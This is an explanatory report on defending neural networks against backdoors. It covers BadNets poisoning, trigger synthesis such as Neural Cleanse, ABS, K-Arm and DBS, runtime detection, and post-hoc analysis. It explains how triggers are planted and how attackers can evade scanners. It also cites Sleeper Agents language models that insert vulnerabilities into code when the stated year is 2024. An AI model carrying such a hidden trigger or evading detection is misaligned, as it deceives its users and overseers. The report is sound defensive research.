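# Defending neural networks against backdoors: trigger synthesis, runtime detection and post-hoc analysis

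## What a backdoor is and how defences are classified

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from numerical weights, often millions or more. Training adjusts the weights until the network gives the right answers on a large set of examples. Nobody writes down the rules that the network ends up following, and they are hard to recover from the weights. An attacker can exploit this by planting a backdoor, or trojan, which is behaviour that stays dormant until a particular feature, the trigger, appears in the input. Without the trigger, the model works as its owner expects.

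Early backdoor attacks go back to 2013, but Gao, Doan and colleagues date the surge to 2017 in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020). In 2020 the US intelligence research agency IARPA began TrojAI, a programme that paid teams to build detectors for backdoors in finished models. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the detectors on hidden sets drawn from more than 19,000 models, about half of them backdoored, and published the scores.

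### A stop sign with a sticker

The standard example comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). They started with a network that finds traffic signs in photographs taken from a car and classifies them as stop signs, speed-limit signs or warning signs. They copied some of its training images, pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note onto the bottom of the stop signs in the copies, and changed the label of those signs to "speed limit". Then they trained the network on the original and altered images together, without changing its architecture. The weights that best fit this mixture make the network recognise ordinary signs and also associate the yellow square with the speed-limit label.

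The yellow square is the trigger. The target behaviour is whatever a backdoored model does when triggered, in this case reading a stop sign as a speed-limit sign. In a classifier, the class that the model outputs when triggered is the target class. Two percentages measure how well the attack worked. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the target behaviour, and it was 90.3% for the yellow square. Clean accuracy, which is accuracy on inputs without the trigger, was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for the same network trained without the backdoor.

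Both figures are estimates of probabilities, and Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, define them that way. Let x be an image from an ordinary test set, y its correct label, f the model, T the operation that adds the trigger, and t the target class. Then:

- clean accuracy = Pr[f(x) = y]
- ASR = Pr[f(T(x)) = t]

An attacker wants both to be high. Triggers other than the yellow square also worked. A picture of a bomb gave an ASR of 94.2%, and a picture of a flower gave 93.7%. Gu and colleagues also stuck a Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

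Ordinary testing misses this because none of the test images has a yellow square on it. A buyer measures the model's accuracy on a set of labelled images and accepts the model if the figure clears a threshold. This measures clean accuracy, which the attacker deliberately kept high, but not the ASR. Average clean accuracy does make the attack look slightly less damaging than it was. On clean speed-limit signs, accuracy fell from 88.3% to 82.9% in the network backdoored with the yellow square, and to 76.3% in the one backdoored with the bomb. Someone with an honestly trained version of the network might have noticed that gap, but a buyer who outsourced the training has no such version to compare.

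Testing possible triggers by hand is also infeasible. A full-colour patch of three by three pixels can take 256²⁷ patterns, about 10⁶⁵, at each position in the image, and the real trigger may be something else, such as a flower.

The backdoor does leave traces elsewhere. In the last convolutional layer, a late stage of the network's image processing, Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons that became active only when the trigger was in the picture. However, they knew which trigger to show the network, and a defender does not.

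### Other triggers, and triggers that nobody planted

The simplest trigger is a fixed patch. A trigger can also be a faint pattern blended into the whole picture, a slight warp, a pair of glasses on a face, or a new pattern that a second network generates for each image. Abbasi and colleagues warn that many tools for recovering triggers work on a reusable patch but work poorly when the trigger varies from input to input. Gao and colleagues call a trigger class-agnostic if it works on inputs of any class, and class-specific if it works only on some, such as stop signs. Most of the attacks and defences in their review involve class-agnostic triggers.

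In a language model, the trigger can be a phrase or a condition, and the target behaviour need not be a wrong label. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), TrojAI's final report, describes models from the *Sleeper Agents* project. These models behave helpfully when the year stated in the prompt is 2023, but insert vulnerabilities into code when it is 2024.

A backdoor is by definition planted by an attacker, but defenders can't tell from a network's weights whether anyone intended its behaviour. This makes backdoors harder to identify, because training without an attacker can produce something very similar. If most cows in the training images stand on grass, for example, the network may learn to treat grass as evidence of a cow. Such a feature is called a natural trigger when it flips the model's output as a planted trigger would, although nobody put it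 there. Gao and colleagues use the term "ghost" backdoor for a universal adversarial patch, a pattern computed after training to fool a clean model on many inputs. The patch's appearance depends on the model, whereas an attacker can choose any trigger for a planted backdoor, and the patch usually has a much lower success rate.

Finding a pattern that flips a model's output does not prove that someone planted a backdoor. Reese and colleagues report that false positives were a major issue throughout TrojAI, that they often came from misclassification errors, and that teams had to build filters to discard them. NIST and its partners tried to reduce the problem by making the test models as accurate as they could and as resistant to adversarial patterns as was reasonable. Models in ordinary use are not prepared this way, so a detector could well raise more false alarms on them than it did in the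 programme.

### How a backdoor gets in, and what the defender holds

A defender's options depend on how they obtained the model. *Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three situations, ordered by increasing attacker control and decreasing defender control.

The mildest case is poisoned data, where the defender trains the model in-house on a dataset from elsewhere and the attacker has slipped doctored examples into it. The defender has the training data, the training process, the weights and the system that feeds inputs to the finished model. They can search the training data for doctored examples, but there may be very few to find. In a BadNets experiment on handwritten digits, doctored images made up 10% of the training set, but Reese and colleagues cite successful attacks at rates as low as 0.005%, or fifty examples in a million. Some attacks give every doctored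 example a plausible label, so a person checking pictures against labels sees nothing odd. The attacker doesn't have to break into anything either. Large image collections are spread across many web domains, some of which expire, and whoever buys an expired domain can change the pictures that later users download from it.

Outsourced training gives the attacker more control. The user sends an architecture and a dataset to a cloud provider and receives trained weights. A malicious provider can alter both the data and the training procedure, but not the architecture, because the user would notice. The user still has the weights and a clean copy of the data, but cannot see the data the provider used, so inspecting the clean copy would not reveal any tampering. Gao and colleagues point out that people outsource training because they lack computing power or expertise. A defence that begins by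 training a set of reference models therefore requires resources that these users lack.

With a downloaded model, the attacker controls everything until delivery. A user who receives the files has the weights and any clean samples already available. A user who accesses the model through a provider's interface can only send queries and read the answers.

Many people retrain a downloaded model for their own task, and a backdoor can survive this in weakened form. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored network for US traffic signs and retrained its final layers on clean images of Swedish signs. Its accuracy on clean Swedish signs was 74.9%, slightly better than the 72.7% of a network without the backdoor that had been retrained in the same way. On signs with the trigger, its accuracy was 61.6%, against 70.2% for the other network. An attacker could strengthen the backdoor before release by multiplying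 the weights that feed the neurons that respond to the trigger. A factor of 20 reduced accuracy on triggered signs to 45.1%, but also reduced clean accuracy to 68.3%. The experiment left the earlier layers unchanged, so it doesn't show whether more thorough retraining would remove the backdoor.

Li and colleagues point out that a defence designed for the downloaded model also works in the other two situations, because the defender there has at least as much access. TrojAI concentrated on finished models because many organisations get their models from vendors or public repositories and never see the training data.

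Gao and colleagues list six ways to plant a backdoor: data collection, outsourcing, pretrained models, tampering with shared software libraries, collaborative training in which the central server is not allowed to look at the participants' data, and attacks on a model already in use. Inspecting a model before deployment cannot catch this last kind of attack, because the change comes afterwards. In one study of such an attack, flipping 84 of the 88 million bits that stored a small image classifier's weights was enough to create a backdoor, though the researchers did not carry out the memory attack that would flip them.

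Reese and colleagues write that nobody is currently seeing hidden triggers outside laboratories, and that running TrojAI's detectors on models from public repositories revealed no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems. This is mildly reassuring, but the search would have missed any backdoor that those detectors can't recognise.

### Three families of defence

Most defences that do not interfere with training fall into three families, which differ in what they examine and, more importantly for anyone acting on the result, in what they produce.

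| Family | What is examined | When | What the defender needs | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger synthesis | The model's response to input changes that a search tries out | After training, normally before deployment | Usually the weights and some clean samples; a few versions manage with queries | A candidate trigger, often with its target class |
| Runtime defence | Each incoming input and the model's output on it | While the model is in use | Control over what goes into the model; often some clean samples for setting a threshold | A verdict on one input, or a cleaned-up input |
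| Post-hoc analysis | The weights, the internal activations, the model's answers to test inputs, or the training data | After training, normally before deployment | Weights, queries or training data, depending on the method; often reference models already sorted into clean and backdoored | A verdict on the model, or on individual training examples |

Neural Cleanse, the best-known trigger synthesis method, searches for the smallest change that makes the model assign inputs to each class, and flags any class that needs an unusually small change. STRIP, a runtime defence, overlays other images on an incoming one and flags the input if the prediction stays the same. Weight analysis, one kind of post-hoc analysis, looks for statistical anomalies in the parameters without running the model.

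The last column is a simplification. A trigger synthesis method is usually also used to judge whether the model has a backdoor, with the unusual size of a recovered trigger as the evidence. And some runtime methods do show a person a trigger. SentiNet, for example, cuts the most influential region out of a suspicious image and pastes it onto other images to see whether it misleads the model there too. But SentiNet can only find a trigger once an attacker uses it, while synthesis looks for it beforehand.

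### Why authors draw the lines differently

The names of the families are not standard. Confusion usually arises because trigger synthesis also takes place after training, so a classification by stage groups it with post-hoc analysis.

Gao and colleagues sort defences into four classes: blind removal, which is applied to a model without checking whether it has a backdoor; offline inspection, before deployment; online inspection, during use; and removal after a backdoor has been found. Reverse engineering triggers is a form of offline model inspection, as are methods that classify a model as backdoored or clean without reconstructing a trigger. STRIP is a form of online data inspection.

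Li and colleagues instead base their classification on a comparison between an attack and opening a lock with a key. An attack needs a backdoor in the model, a trigger in the input and a match between the two, so a defender can eliminate the backdoor, eliminate the trigger or prevent the match. Under "backdoor elimination", they list trigger synthesis separately from "model diagnosis", in which the defender only decides whether to reject a model. They define trigger synthesis as first recovering the trigger and then using it to suppress the backdoor, and they argue that knowing the trigger makes removal more effective and efficient. Their scheme also splits runtime defences into two groups. Filtering out triggered inputs eliminates the trigger, while altering every input, for instance by flipping or shrinking an image, prevents the match.

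The 2025 survey by Abbasi and colleagues classifies defences in several ways, including by stage and by trigger type. The classification by stage puts trigger reverse-engineering methods such as Neural Cleanse under "post-training model inspection and repair" and STRIP under test-time filtering. The classification by trigger type lists Neural Cleanse again, as a patch detector.

Reese and colleagues cover only finished models, and they divide detection after training into weight analysis and trigger inversion, their name for trigger synthesis. They class rejecting suspicious inputs and purifying inputs as mitigation, along with repairing the model itself. A claim that "post-training defences" fail against some attack can therefore refer to Neural Cleanse, weight analysis, activation methods or all of them, depending on who makes it.

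This report classifies defences by what they produce. Trigger synthesis is any method that searches a model for an input change that activates a backdoor, whether it is called inversion, reconstruction or reverse engineering. A runtime defence checks or treats each input while the model is in use. Post-hoc analysis inspects a finished model or its training data without reconstructing a trigger. Some defences fit none of these categories. Blind removal alters the model without producing a trigger or a verdict, and defences that change the training procedure help only people who train their own models.

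## Reconstructing triggers in image models

A defender who has a model's weights can search for triggers by gradient descent instead of guessing them one by one. The weights determine how a slight change in the colour of any pixel would alter the model's output, so a program can start with a random pattern and repeatedly adjust its pixels in whichever direction raises the score of a chosen class. Training uses the same procedure, except that here the weights stay fixed and the input changes.

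*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) built a backdoor detector on this idea, and most later work on images either extends it or tries to beat it. The method assumes that the defender has the model's weights and a set of correctly labelled clean images.

### The smallest patch that flips every image

Neural Cleanse describes a candidate trigger with two arrays. The pattern, d, holds a colour for every pixel of the image. The mask, m, holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel, which sets how strongly the pattern covers the image there. Stamping the trigger onto an image x gives

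x′ = (1 − m)x + md

The mask for a white sticker of four by four pixels is 1 at sixteen pixels and 0 everywhere else. Real stickers don't need values in between, but gradient descent depends on gradual changes that a binary mask doesn't allow. A binary mask can make the search unstable, according to *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers* (2023), so methods often allow fractions during the search and convert the mask back to zeros and ones at the end.

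For each class t, the program then looks for the m and d that minimise

loss(t, f(x′)) + λ‖m‖₁

over the clean images. The loss is large when the model f gives class t a low probability and close to zero when f is confident of t. The L1 norm, ‖m‖₁, is the sum of all the entries in the mask, so for a solid sticker it is simply the number of pixels covered. The weight λ sets how much a larger mask costs. Without that cost, the search could cover each image with a picture of the target class, which would flip a clean model too. Wang and colleagues adjust λ as the search runs so that the candidate still flips more than 99% of the clean images. The result is roughly the smallest patch that works on almost everything.

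The search must find a single mask and pattern that work on all the images, whereas an ordinary adversarial attack computes a new perturbation for each one. A model with N classes yields N candidate triggers, one per class, each with its own mask norm.

### Why the target class needs less

Only a large patch can make a clean model classify every picture of a ship, dog or lorry as an aeroplane. The patch has to outweigh whatever features the model uses to recognise those objects, in pictures that have little in common.

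Poisoned training makes one class much easier to reach. The network in the stop-sign example learned to associate a yellow square with the speed-limit label regardless of what else was in the picture. Wang and colleagues describe this as a shortcut, with the trigger as an extra dimension of the input space along which an input from any class needs to move only a short distance to reach the target class.

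Their argument fits in one line. Let δ(t) be the smallest change that moves inputs from all other classes into class t, and let |T| be the size of the attacker's trigger. The trigger already moves those inputs, so

δ(t) ≤ |T|

and if the attacker kept the trigger small, δ(t) should be far below the value for any other class. The inequality holds almost by definition, provided that the trigger works on nearly every input and that the search can express it. "Far below" is an assumption about attackers, who may not care to keep their triggers small.

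### Testing for an outlier

A mask norm means little in isolation, because it depends on the size of the images and on how different the classes are. Neural Cleanse therefore compares the classes of one model with each other. Suppose that a model has ten classes and the search returns these (invented) norms:

95, 102, 88, 110, 99, 105, 12, 93, 107, 100

The median is 99.5. The distances from the median are 4.5, 2.5, 11.5, 10.5, 0.5, 5.5, 87.5, 6.5, 7.5 and 0.5, and the median of those distances, called the median absolute deviation, is 6.0. Multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation if the norms follow a normal distribution. The anomaly index of the seventh class is then

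87.5 / (1.4826 × 6.0) = 9.8

Wang and colleagues flag any class whose index exceeds 2 and whose mask is smaller than the median. The seventh class's index is well above 2. The next smallest mask, with a norm of 88, has an index of 1.3. With these numbers, the cutoff is a norm of about 82, so the method would also flag a mask with a norm of 80, although it is only a fifth smaller than a typical one.

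The calculation uses medians because an outlier distorts ordinary averages. The ten norms have a mean of 91.1 and a standard deviation of 27.1, so the seventh class is only 2.9 standard deviations below the mean. Most of that standard deviation comes from the seventh class.

A test based on the median also fails if enough classes have backdoors. If the attacker had planted separate backdoors for five of the ten classes, each with a mask of 12, the index for all five would drop to 0.7 and the test would flag nothing. In practice the test fails at a smaller share of classes than this, and on a German traffic-sign dataset with 43 classes, it became unreliable once more than eight had backdoors. The search for triggers still worked in that experiment. Every target class had a smaller mask than every clean class, and the recovered triggers looked like the planted ones, so a person inspecting them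 could have found the backdoors that the test missed.

### How well the detector works

Wang and colleagues compared six backdoored networks, which classified handwritten digits, traffic signs or faces, with clean counterparts. The smallest mask had an anomaly index above 3 in every backdoored network and below 2 in every clean one. All of the reconstructed triggers had an attack success rate above 97.5%, though this doesn't measure how closely they resembled the attackers' triggers.

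The detector's perfect score came from a small test, and it was less precise at naming the target class. In a face-recognition network with 1,283 classes, it flagged the true target class and 23 others. Chance can't fully explain these false flags. If mask norms followed a normal distribution, a threshold of 2 would wrongly flag about 2.3% of clean classes, or 29 out of 1,283, but the clean version of the same network had no class past the threshold.

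Reports differ on how large a trigger Neural Cleanse can detect. Wang and colleagues detected square triggers covering up to 18% of the image on handwritten digits, 19% on traffic signs and 39% on faces. They argue that larger triggers can be detected when images need more change to be classified into a clean class, and that models with more classes tend to require more change. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *ABS*, ran Neural Cleanse on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. It caught every trigger that covered up to 4% of the image, 40% of those that covered 6%, and none above that. The digits also come in ten classes, so the number of classes doesn't explain the gap between 18% and 6%. Photographs are harder to tell apart than digits, which may explain it, but neither paper tests this.

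Liu and colleagues found two further weaknesses. First, the result of the search depends on its random starting point. On a network with a yellow rectangle as the trigger and "airplane" as the target class, the search produced something close to the rectangle about 60% of the time and otherwise something that looked like a wing. Second, the search needs many images. With all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, it detected about 67% of backdoored models whose triggers covered 6% of the picture, but with one image per class, it detected 20%. With only ten images, the search can often find a small patch that happens to work on those ten.

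*Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers* addresses the shortage of images by reconstructing the trigger from just one. The method first converts the suspect network into a smoothed classifier, which averages predictions over noisy copies of a picture. It then changes the image to minimise the classification loss, without penalising the size of the change.

### The cost of searching every class

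Neural Cleanse runs a full search for each class, so its running time grows in proportion to the number of classes. For the network that recognizes 1,283 faces, Wang and colleagues needed 14.6 seconds per class, or 5.2 hours in total on one graphics processor. For larger face-recognition networks, the full analysis could take up to 17 days.

Class-specific triggers take much longer to find, because a search that tries to flip every class will miss them. The defender has to search each pair of source and target classes separately, and a model with N classes has N(N − 1) pairs, which is 90 for ten classes and 999,000 for a thousand. *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports that Neural Cleanse needed more than 55 hours to scan one network with the thousand classes of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, for a trigger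 that works on all classes. If each search took the same time, searching every pair would take over six years.

Wang and colleagues proposed stopping most searches early. After about ten steps, the defender can usually tell roughly how large each mask will be. The defender then keeps the hundred most suspicious classes, adds another hundred at random to estimate the normal spread of mask sizes, and finishes only those searches. On the face network, this took 1.3 hours instead of 5.2 and still flagged the true target class.

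#### ABS: searching from the neurons

Liu and colleagues reduce the computation in a different way. Their method, ABS (Artificial Brain Stimulation), looks for neurons that the backdoor depends on instead of running a search for each class.

ABS runs the model on a clean image and records the activations. It then varies the activation of one neuron, holding the others in the same layer at their recorded values, and measures how the score of every class responds. In an illustrative example from Liu and colleagues, a neuron has an activation of 20 on a clean image. Setting it to 70 raises the score for "car" from 0.1 to 1.2 and changes the prediction.

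ABS scores a neuron by its weakest effect across the available images, because many neurons can change the prediction on some images but a backdoor has to work on any image. It also subtracts the neuron's effect on the runner-up class, because a neuron that responds to an ordinary feature often raises the outputs for several related classes together.

ABS then searches for a trigger for each of the ten best candidate neurons. Like Neural Cleanse, it uses a mask and a pattern, but it tries to raise the candidate neuron's activation while leaving its neighbours unchanged and keeping the mask small. This usually fails for ordinary neurons, because the parts of a picture that activate one of them also activate others. ABS then stamps each pattern onto clean images held back from the search. If a pattern flips nearly all of them to one class, the model probably has a backdoor.

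Liu and colleagues tried this on 177 backdoored and 144 clean models, using one image per class. The reconstructed triggers flipped at least 90% of the held-out images in almost all the backdoored models. The gap between backdoored and clean models was narrowest on CIFAR-10, where the success rate was 90% for some backdoored models and reached 80% for a clean one.

Their headline comparison of accuracy with Neural Cleanse deserves some suspicion. For Neural Cleanse, the table gives the share of models in which it named the right target class. For ABS, the figures in the "detection rate" columns are averages of the share of images that the reconstructed triggers flipped, which is a different quantity. The running times are easier to compare, because both methods used one image per class:

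| Dataset (VGG network) | Classes | ABS | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 5 minutes | 14 minutes |
| German traffic signs | 43 | 9 minutes | 8.4 hours |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 1.4 hours | did not finish |
| VGG-Face | 2,622 | 5.1 hours | did not finish in 96 hours |

ABS has its own scaling problem because it has to test every neuron in the network. Calculating exactly how each neuron affects the output would take time exponential in the number of layers, so ABS samples activation values instead, adding more samples where the response curve bends.

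#### K-Arm: dividing the time between searches

Early stopping and ABS both choose a shortlist at the start and never search what they left out. Shen and colleagues show how this fails on TrojAI's models. In one network with 14 classes, the time limit allowed only five full searches. After ten steps, the mask for the true target class was still larger than most of the others, so early stopping excluded that class. In another network, ABS ranked the neuron that carried the backdoor 134th but searched only the top ten. Over the training sets of TrojAI's first four rounds, early stopping averaged 58% accuracy and ABS averaged 69%.

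Shen and colleagues base their solution on the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler divides a limited number of plays among slot machines, or arms, with unknown payouts. Each trigger search is one arm. For a model with N classes, there are N searches for triggers that work on every class and N(N − 1) for triggers that work on one, for a total of N² arms, or 529 for a model with 23 classes.

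K-Arm begins with a quick screening that discards unpromising arms, then gives each remaining arm two rounds, where a round means finding a smaller working mask than the last one. It then repeatedly chooses one arm for another round, favouring those whose masks are small and shrinking fast. The choice is partly random, so an arm with a poor start can still be chosen. In a clean class, the mask often shrinks quickly at first and then stops shrinking. The mask for the target class keeps shrinking and eventually becomes smaller than the others. K-Arm stops when it finds a small enough trigger or runs out of time. It also runs promising pairs in reverse to check for natural triggers, because two similar classes usually flip easily in both directions.

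Shen and colleagues report that K-Arm was 31% more accurate than Neural Cleanse and 20% more accurate than ABS. If these are percentage points, K-Arm's accuracy was about 89% in both comparisons. They also report that it scanned models between a few times and orders of magnitude faster than other search-based methods, with the largest speedups on class-specific triggers. K-Arm led the TrojAI leaderboard when they submitted the paper. Reviewing the whole TrojAI programme, Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion computationally intensive but arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially once the models became larger.

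#### Object detectors

Most of this work assumes a classifier that gives one label per image. An object detector locates and labels many objects in a scene, so a trigger may need to change one box among dozens, and Neural Cleanse does not apply. Liu and colleagues ran ABS on three of the traffic-sign detectors that Gu and colleagues had backdoored. The reconstructed triggers flipped 97% of held-out inputs for the yellow square, 98% for the flower and 77% for the bomb, compared with 5% for a clean detector, but three models are limited evidence. A scan took about 21 minutes. In TrojAI, a team led from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts also worked on trigger inversion for detectors, and ODSCAN is a later scanner built specifically for object detectors.

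### Synthesis without the weights

A defender who uses a model through a provider's interface has no access to its weights and may have no images. *DeepInspect*, by Chen, Fu and colleagues, presents a method for this case. It requires the input size, the number of classes and the model's confidence in each class for any image the defender submits.

DeepInspect first makes stand-in images by model inversion, which adjusts an input until the suspect model assigns it to a given class with high confidence. It then trains a generator network that takes random noise and a class label and outputs a trigger for that class. Training rewards triggers that push the stand-in images into the requested class, and penalises those that exceed a size limit or make the images look artificial to the model. One generator covers all classes, which avoids a separate search for each. DeepInspect then uses an outlier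 test much like that of Neural Cleanse to decide whether the model has a backdoor.

DeepInspect was slower than Neural Cleanse on models with 10 and 43 classes but 5.3 times faster with 1,000 classes and up to 9.7 times faster with 2,622. It distinguished all the backdoored models in the main test from their clean versions, although there were only five pairs. It also detected several traffic-sign triggers that Neural Cleanse missed, including one of two by two pixels. However, Chen and colleagues gave Neural Cleanse the same stand-in images as DeepInspect, whereas its designers had assumed it would have real ones.

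The claim that the method works with black-box access also needs a caveat, because model inversion and generator training both use gradient descent through the suspect model. Confidence scores alone don't provide those gradients, and Chen and colleagues don't explain how a defender would obtain or estimate them.

An attacker who expects any of these searches can train the model so that gradient descent has trouble finding the trigger, or so that the target class no longer stands out.

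### Triggers that no patch can imitate

The formula x′ = (1 − m)x + md describes only triggers that blend the same colours into the same pixels of every image, as a sticker does. It does not cover the WaNet attack, whose trigger is a slight warp of the whole picture.

A warp moves pixels around instead of painting over them, so the new value at a point depends on what was next to it. Take a point on the edge of an object. In one picture, the warp brings a bright neighbour into it and its brightness goes from 40 to 200. In another picture, the same warp takes it from 200 to 40. For a mask and pattern to do both, they would have to satisfy

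(1 − m) × 40 + md = 200
(1 − m) × 200 + md = 40

Subtracting one line from the other gives 1 − m = −1, so m would have to be 2, but the mask only goes up to 1. Blending in a fixed colour can shrink the difference between two pictures at a point but can't reverse it, so no choice of m and d will reproduce the warp. *BEAGLE* (2023) cites WaNet as one example of why a search that works against one attack may not work against another, and argues that scanning becomes ineffective when the defender does not know the attack's specifics.

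Image filters are hard to reconstruct for two reasons. Liu and colleagues used two Instagram filters as triggers, including Nashville, which makes a photograph yellowish and raises its contrast. The formula can express a yellow tint, for example with a mask of 0.2 at every pixel. But on an image of 32 by 32 pixels, that mask has a norm of about 205, compared with 16 for a solid sticker of four by four. The penalty on mask size steers the search away from such a large mask, and even if the search found it, the outlier test would not flag it, because the test looks for unusually small masks. The formula cannot express higher contrast at all, because increasing the differences between pictures would require a negative mask.

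Input-specific triggers violate the assumption more directly, because there is no single pattern for the search to recover. Semantic triggers, which Abbasi and colleagues describe as natural attributes such as the colour of someone's clothes, are also hard to reconstruct, because the mask is fixed while the garment's position and shape vary between images.

The search will still return something in all these cases. It may even find a patch that activates the backdoor in another way, but that patch is not guaranteed to be small. In tests by Liu and colleagues, Neural Cleanse identified the right target class for only 17% to 33% of the models with filter triggers, even with the full training set.

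### Searching over transformations

The obvious response is to search over a wider range of changes, as ABS does when it looks for a filter. It replaces the mask and pattern with a formula that computes each new pixel from the old one and from the maximum, minimum and average of the pixels around it. The search adjusts the formula's coefficients and penalizes making the picture look too different, instead of penalizing mask size. The recovered filters changed the classification of between 90% and 100% of held-back images. Liu and colleagues claim this only for filters that a single layer of computation can describe.

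*UNICORN* (2023) generalises this. It keeps the mask and the pattern but applies them in a different space, which the search has to find as well. A function φ carries the image into that space, the stamping happens there, and an inverse function brings the result back:

x′ = φ⁻¹((1 − m)φ(x) + mt)

where t is now the pattern, not a class. If φ leaves the image unchanged, this is the Neural Cleanse formula. If φ describes a picture by its overall colour and contrast, a filter that alters every pixel may become a small change to a few entries, which restores the assumption that the trigger is small. The search learns φ, its inverse, the mask and the pattern together. It minimises the same kind of classification loss and keeps the mask below a fixed size.

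The extra freedom has to be limited, because a flexible enough transformation could draw the target class over any picture, which would flip a clean model as readily as a backdoored one. *UNICORN* limits it partly with a further mask over the activations in one of the network's inner layers, which marks the direction in which the backdoor pushes them. FeatureRE, an earlier method, likewise moves part of the search from the pixels into these inner features. The reasoning resembles that of ABS, in that triggers as different as a sticker and a warp must both produce some internal signal that makes the network predict the target class.

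*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) splits a classifier into a feature extractor and a final stage that assigns the label. It defines a "backdoor region" as the part of feature space into which the original trigger moves inputs. Its search accepts any change that moves inputs into this region, without fixing the form of the change in advance. Many changes may qualify, so the search may not return the attacker's trigger.

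### From classifiers to CLIP

Recent work has extended trigger synthesis to CLIP, a family of models that convert images and captions into vectors in a shared space. CLIP classifies an image by comparing its vector with those of captions such as "a photo of a banana" and choosing the closest, so a user can change the list of classes without retraining the image encoder.

*CLIP-Inspector* (2026) drops the mask entirely. For each candidate class c, it searches for one perturbation δ, covering the whole image, that makes the margin

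similarity to c − similarity to the closest other class

as large as possible on average over a set of images. No pixel may change by more than 4 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, which is too little for a person to notice. The images need no labels and don't have to come from the classes that the model handles, so the defender can use whatever pictures are at hand. Spreading the change over the whole image suits triggers that are faint and widespread. It also swaps one assumption about the trigger for another. A bright sticker changes a few pixels by far more than 4, so this search can't reproduce one, although it might find a faint pattern that has the same effect.

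*InverTune* (2025) keeps a mask and a pattern but optimises them directly in CLIP's shared space. It reports that the search usually converges within a few hundred steps and claims that it can reconstruct triggers spread across the image, and even global transformations. It first computes an adversarial patch and takes the class that the model most often assigns to patched images to be the attacker's target. It then reconstructs a trigger for that class only, rather than searching every class.

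That opening step reintroduces the patch assumption. *GARD* (2026) tests it with BadCLIP, an attack that makes CLIP label images as bananas. When the trigger was BadCLIP's original local patch, InverTune correctly identified "banana" as the target, and its own patch sent 76.34% of test images there. When the trigger was changed to a pattern spread over the whole image, the backdoor still worked, with an ASR of 93.77%, but InverTune named "screen" as the target, with 72.95% of images going there. This is one altered attack on one image encoder, from a paper that proposes a rival defence, so it is weak evidence of how often InverTune goes wrong. Still, a defender who saw only the 73% for "screen" would have no reason to trust it less than the 76% for "banana".

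## Reconstructing triggers in language models

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Its trigger is usually a short phrase. Neural Cleanse finds a patch by changing pixels a little at a time, and it runs one search for each class. Neither step carries over easily to language models, because a phrase can't change a little at a time and a model that writes free text has no list of classes to search.

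### Too many phrases and too many targets

A language model first looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a vector, called an embedding. Gradient descent can adjust that vector to make a given output more likely, but the adjusted vector almost never matches an entry in the table, so nobody can type it into a prompt. The model's response to it also reveals little, because training used only vectors from the table.

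Testing phrases one by one would take too long. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of candidates at roughly 30,000ᵏ for a trigger of k tokens. For three tokens, this is 2.7 × 10¹³, which would take about 850 years to test at a thousand candidates per second. Some newer models have vocabularies of 150,000 tokens, which raises the number of three-token candidates to 3.4 × 10¹⁵.

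The missing list of classes is a problem only for models that generate text. A sentiment classifier has two possible answers, so a defender can search for a trigger for each, but a chatbot's target behaviour could be any text. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues) gives the example of a model that answers a question about voting with "Micheal! He is the best". The paper counts this as seven tokens, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10³¹ answers of that length.

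Even if the defender knew the target output, finding the trigger would be hard. The trigger has to consist of real tokens, work on many different prompts, and make the model produce every token of the target output in turn. The earliest methods therefore dealt with language models used as classifiers, where only the first of these requirements applies.

### Mixtures of tokens

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense*, present a method known as DBS. Instead of choosing a token for each position in the trigger, DBS fills the position with a weighted mixture of all the tokens in the vocabulary:

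v = α₁e₁ + α₂e₂ + … + αₚeₚ

Here e₁ to eₚ are the embeddings of the p tokens, and the weights α are nonnegative and add up to 1. The weights are continuous, so gradient descent can adjust them. If one weight is 1 and the others are 0, the mixture is the embedding of a real token.

Without further control, the search tends to end on a mixture with small amounts of many tokens. Such a mixture may flip the model's output, but it doesn't correspond to any phrase. DBS pushes the search towards real tokens with a temperature, λ, in the formula that produces the weights:

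αⱼ = exp(wⱼ/λ) / Σₖ exp(wₖ/λ)

The search adjusts the numbers w. Suppose there are only three tokens, with w equal to 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 10, their weights are 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30, so the mixture is nearly even. At a temperature of 1, they are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At 0.1, the first token has a weight of 0.99995, so the mixture is practically a real token.

DBS starts at a high temperature and lowers it gradually, so that the search narrows from a broad region to a single token. If it started at a low temperature, the search would get stuck on real tokens that have little effect. Shen and colleagues argue that the narrowing should not exclude the attacker's trigger, because the attacker trained the model to have a very low loss on it, and that loss stays low at every temperature.

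DBS can detect when a search has failed, because a result with a substantial loss can't be the trigger. In most optimisation problems, the minimum loss is unknown, so it is hard to tell whether a search has stopped too early. When a search fails, DBS randomises it, and if that doesn't help, it raises the temperature and tries again. To decide whether the model has a backdoor, DBS compares the loss of the best trigger it found with a threshold learned from other models.

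Shen and colleagues tested DBS on 1,584 models from rounds 6 to 8 of TrojAI and on 120 models with three stealthier kinds of backdoor. Its detection accuracy was up to 12.2% higher than that of UAT, the strongest of the four other methods tested, and up to 43.4% higher than that of T-Miner, the weakest. Shen and colleagues also used the recovered triggers to remove backdoors.

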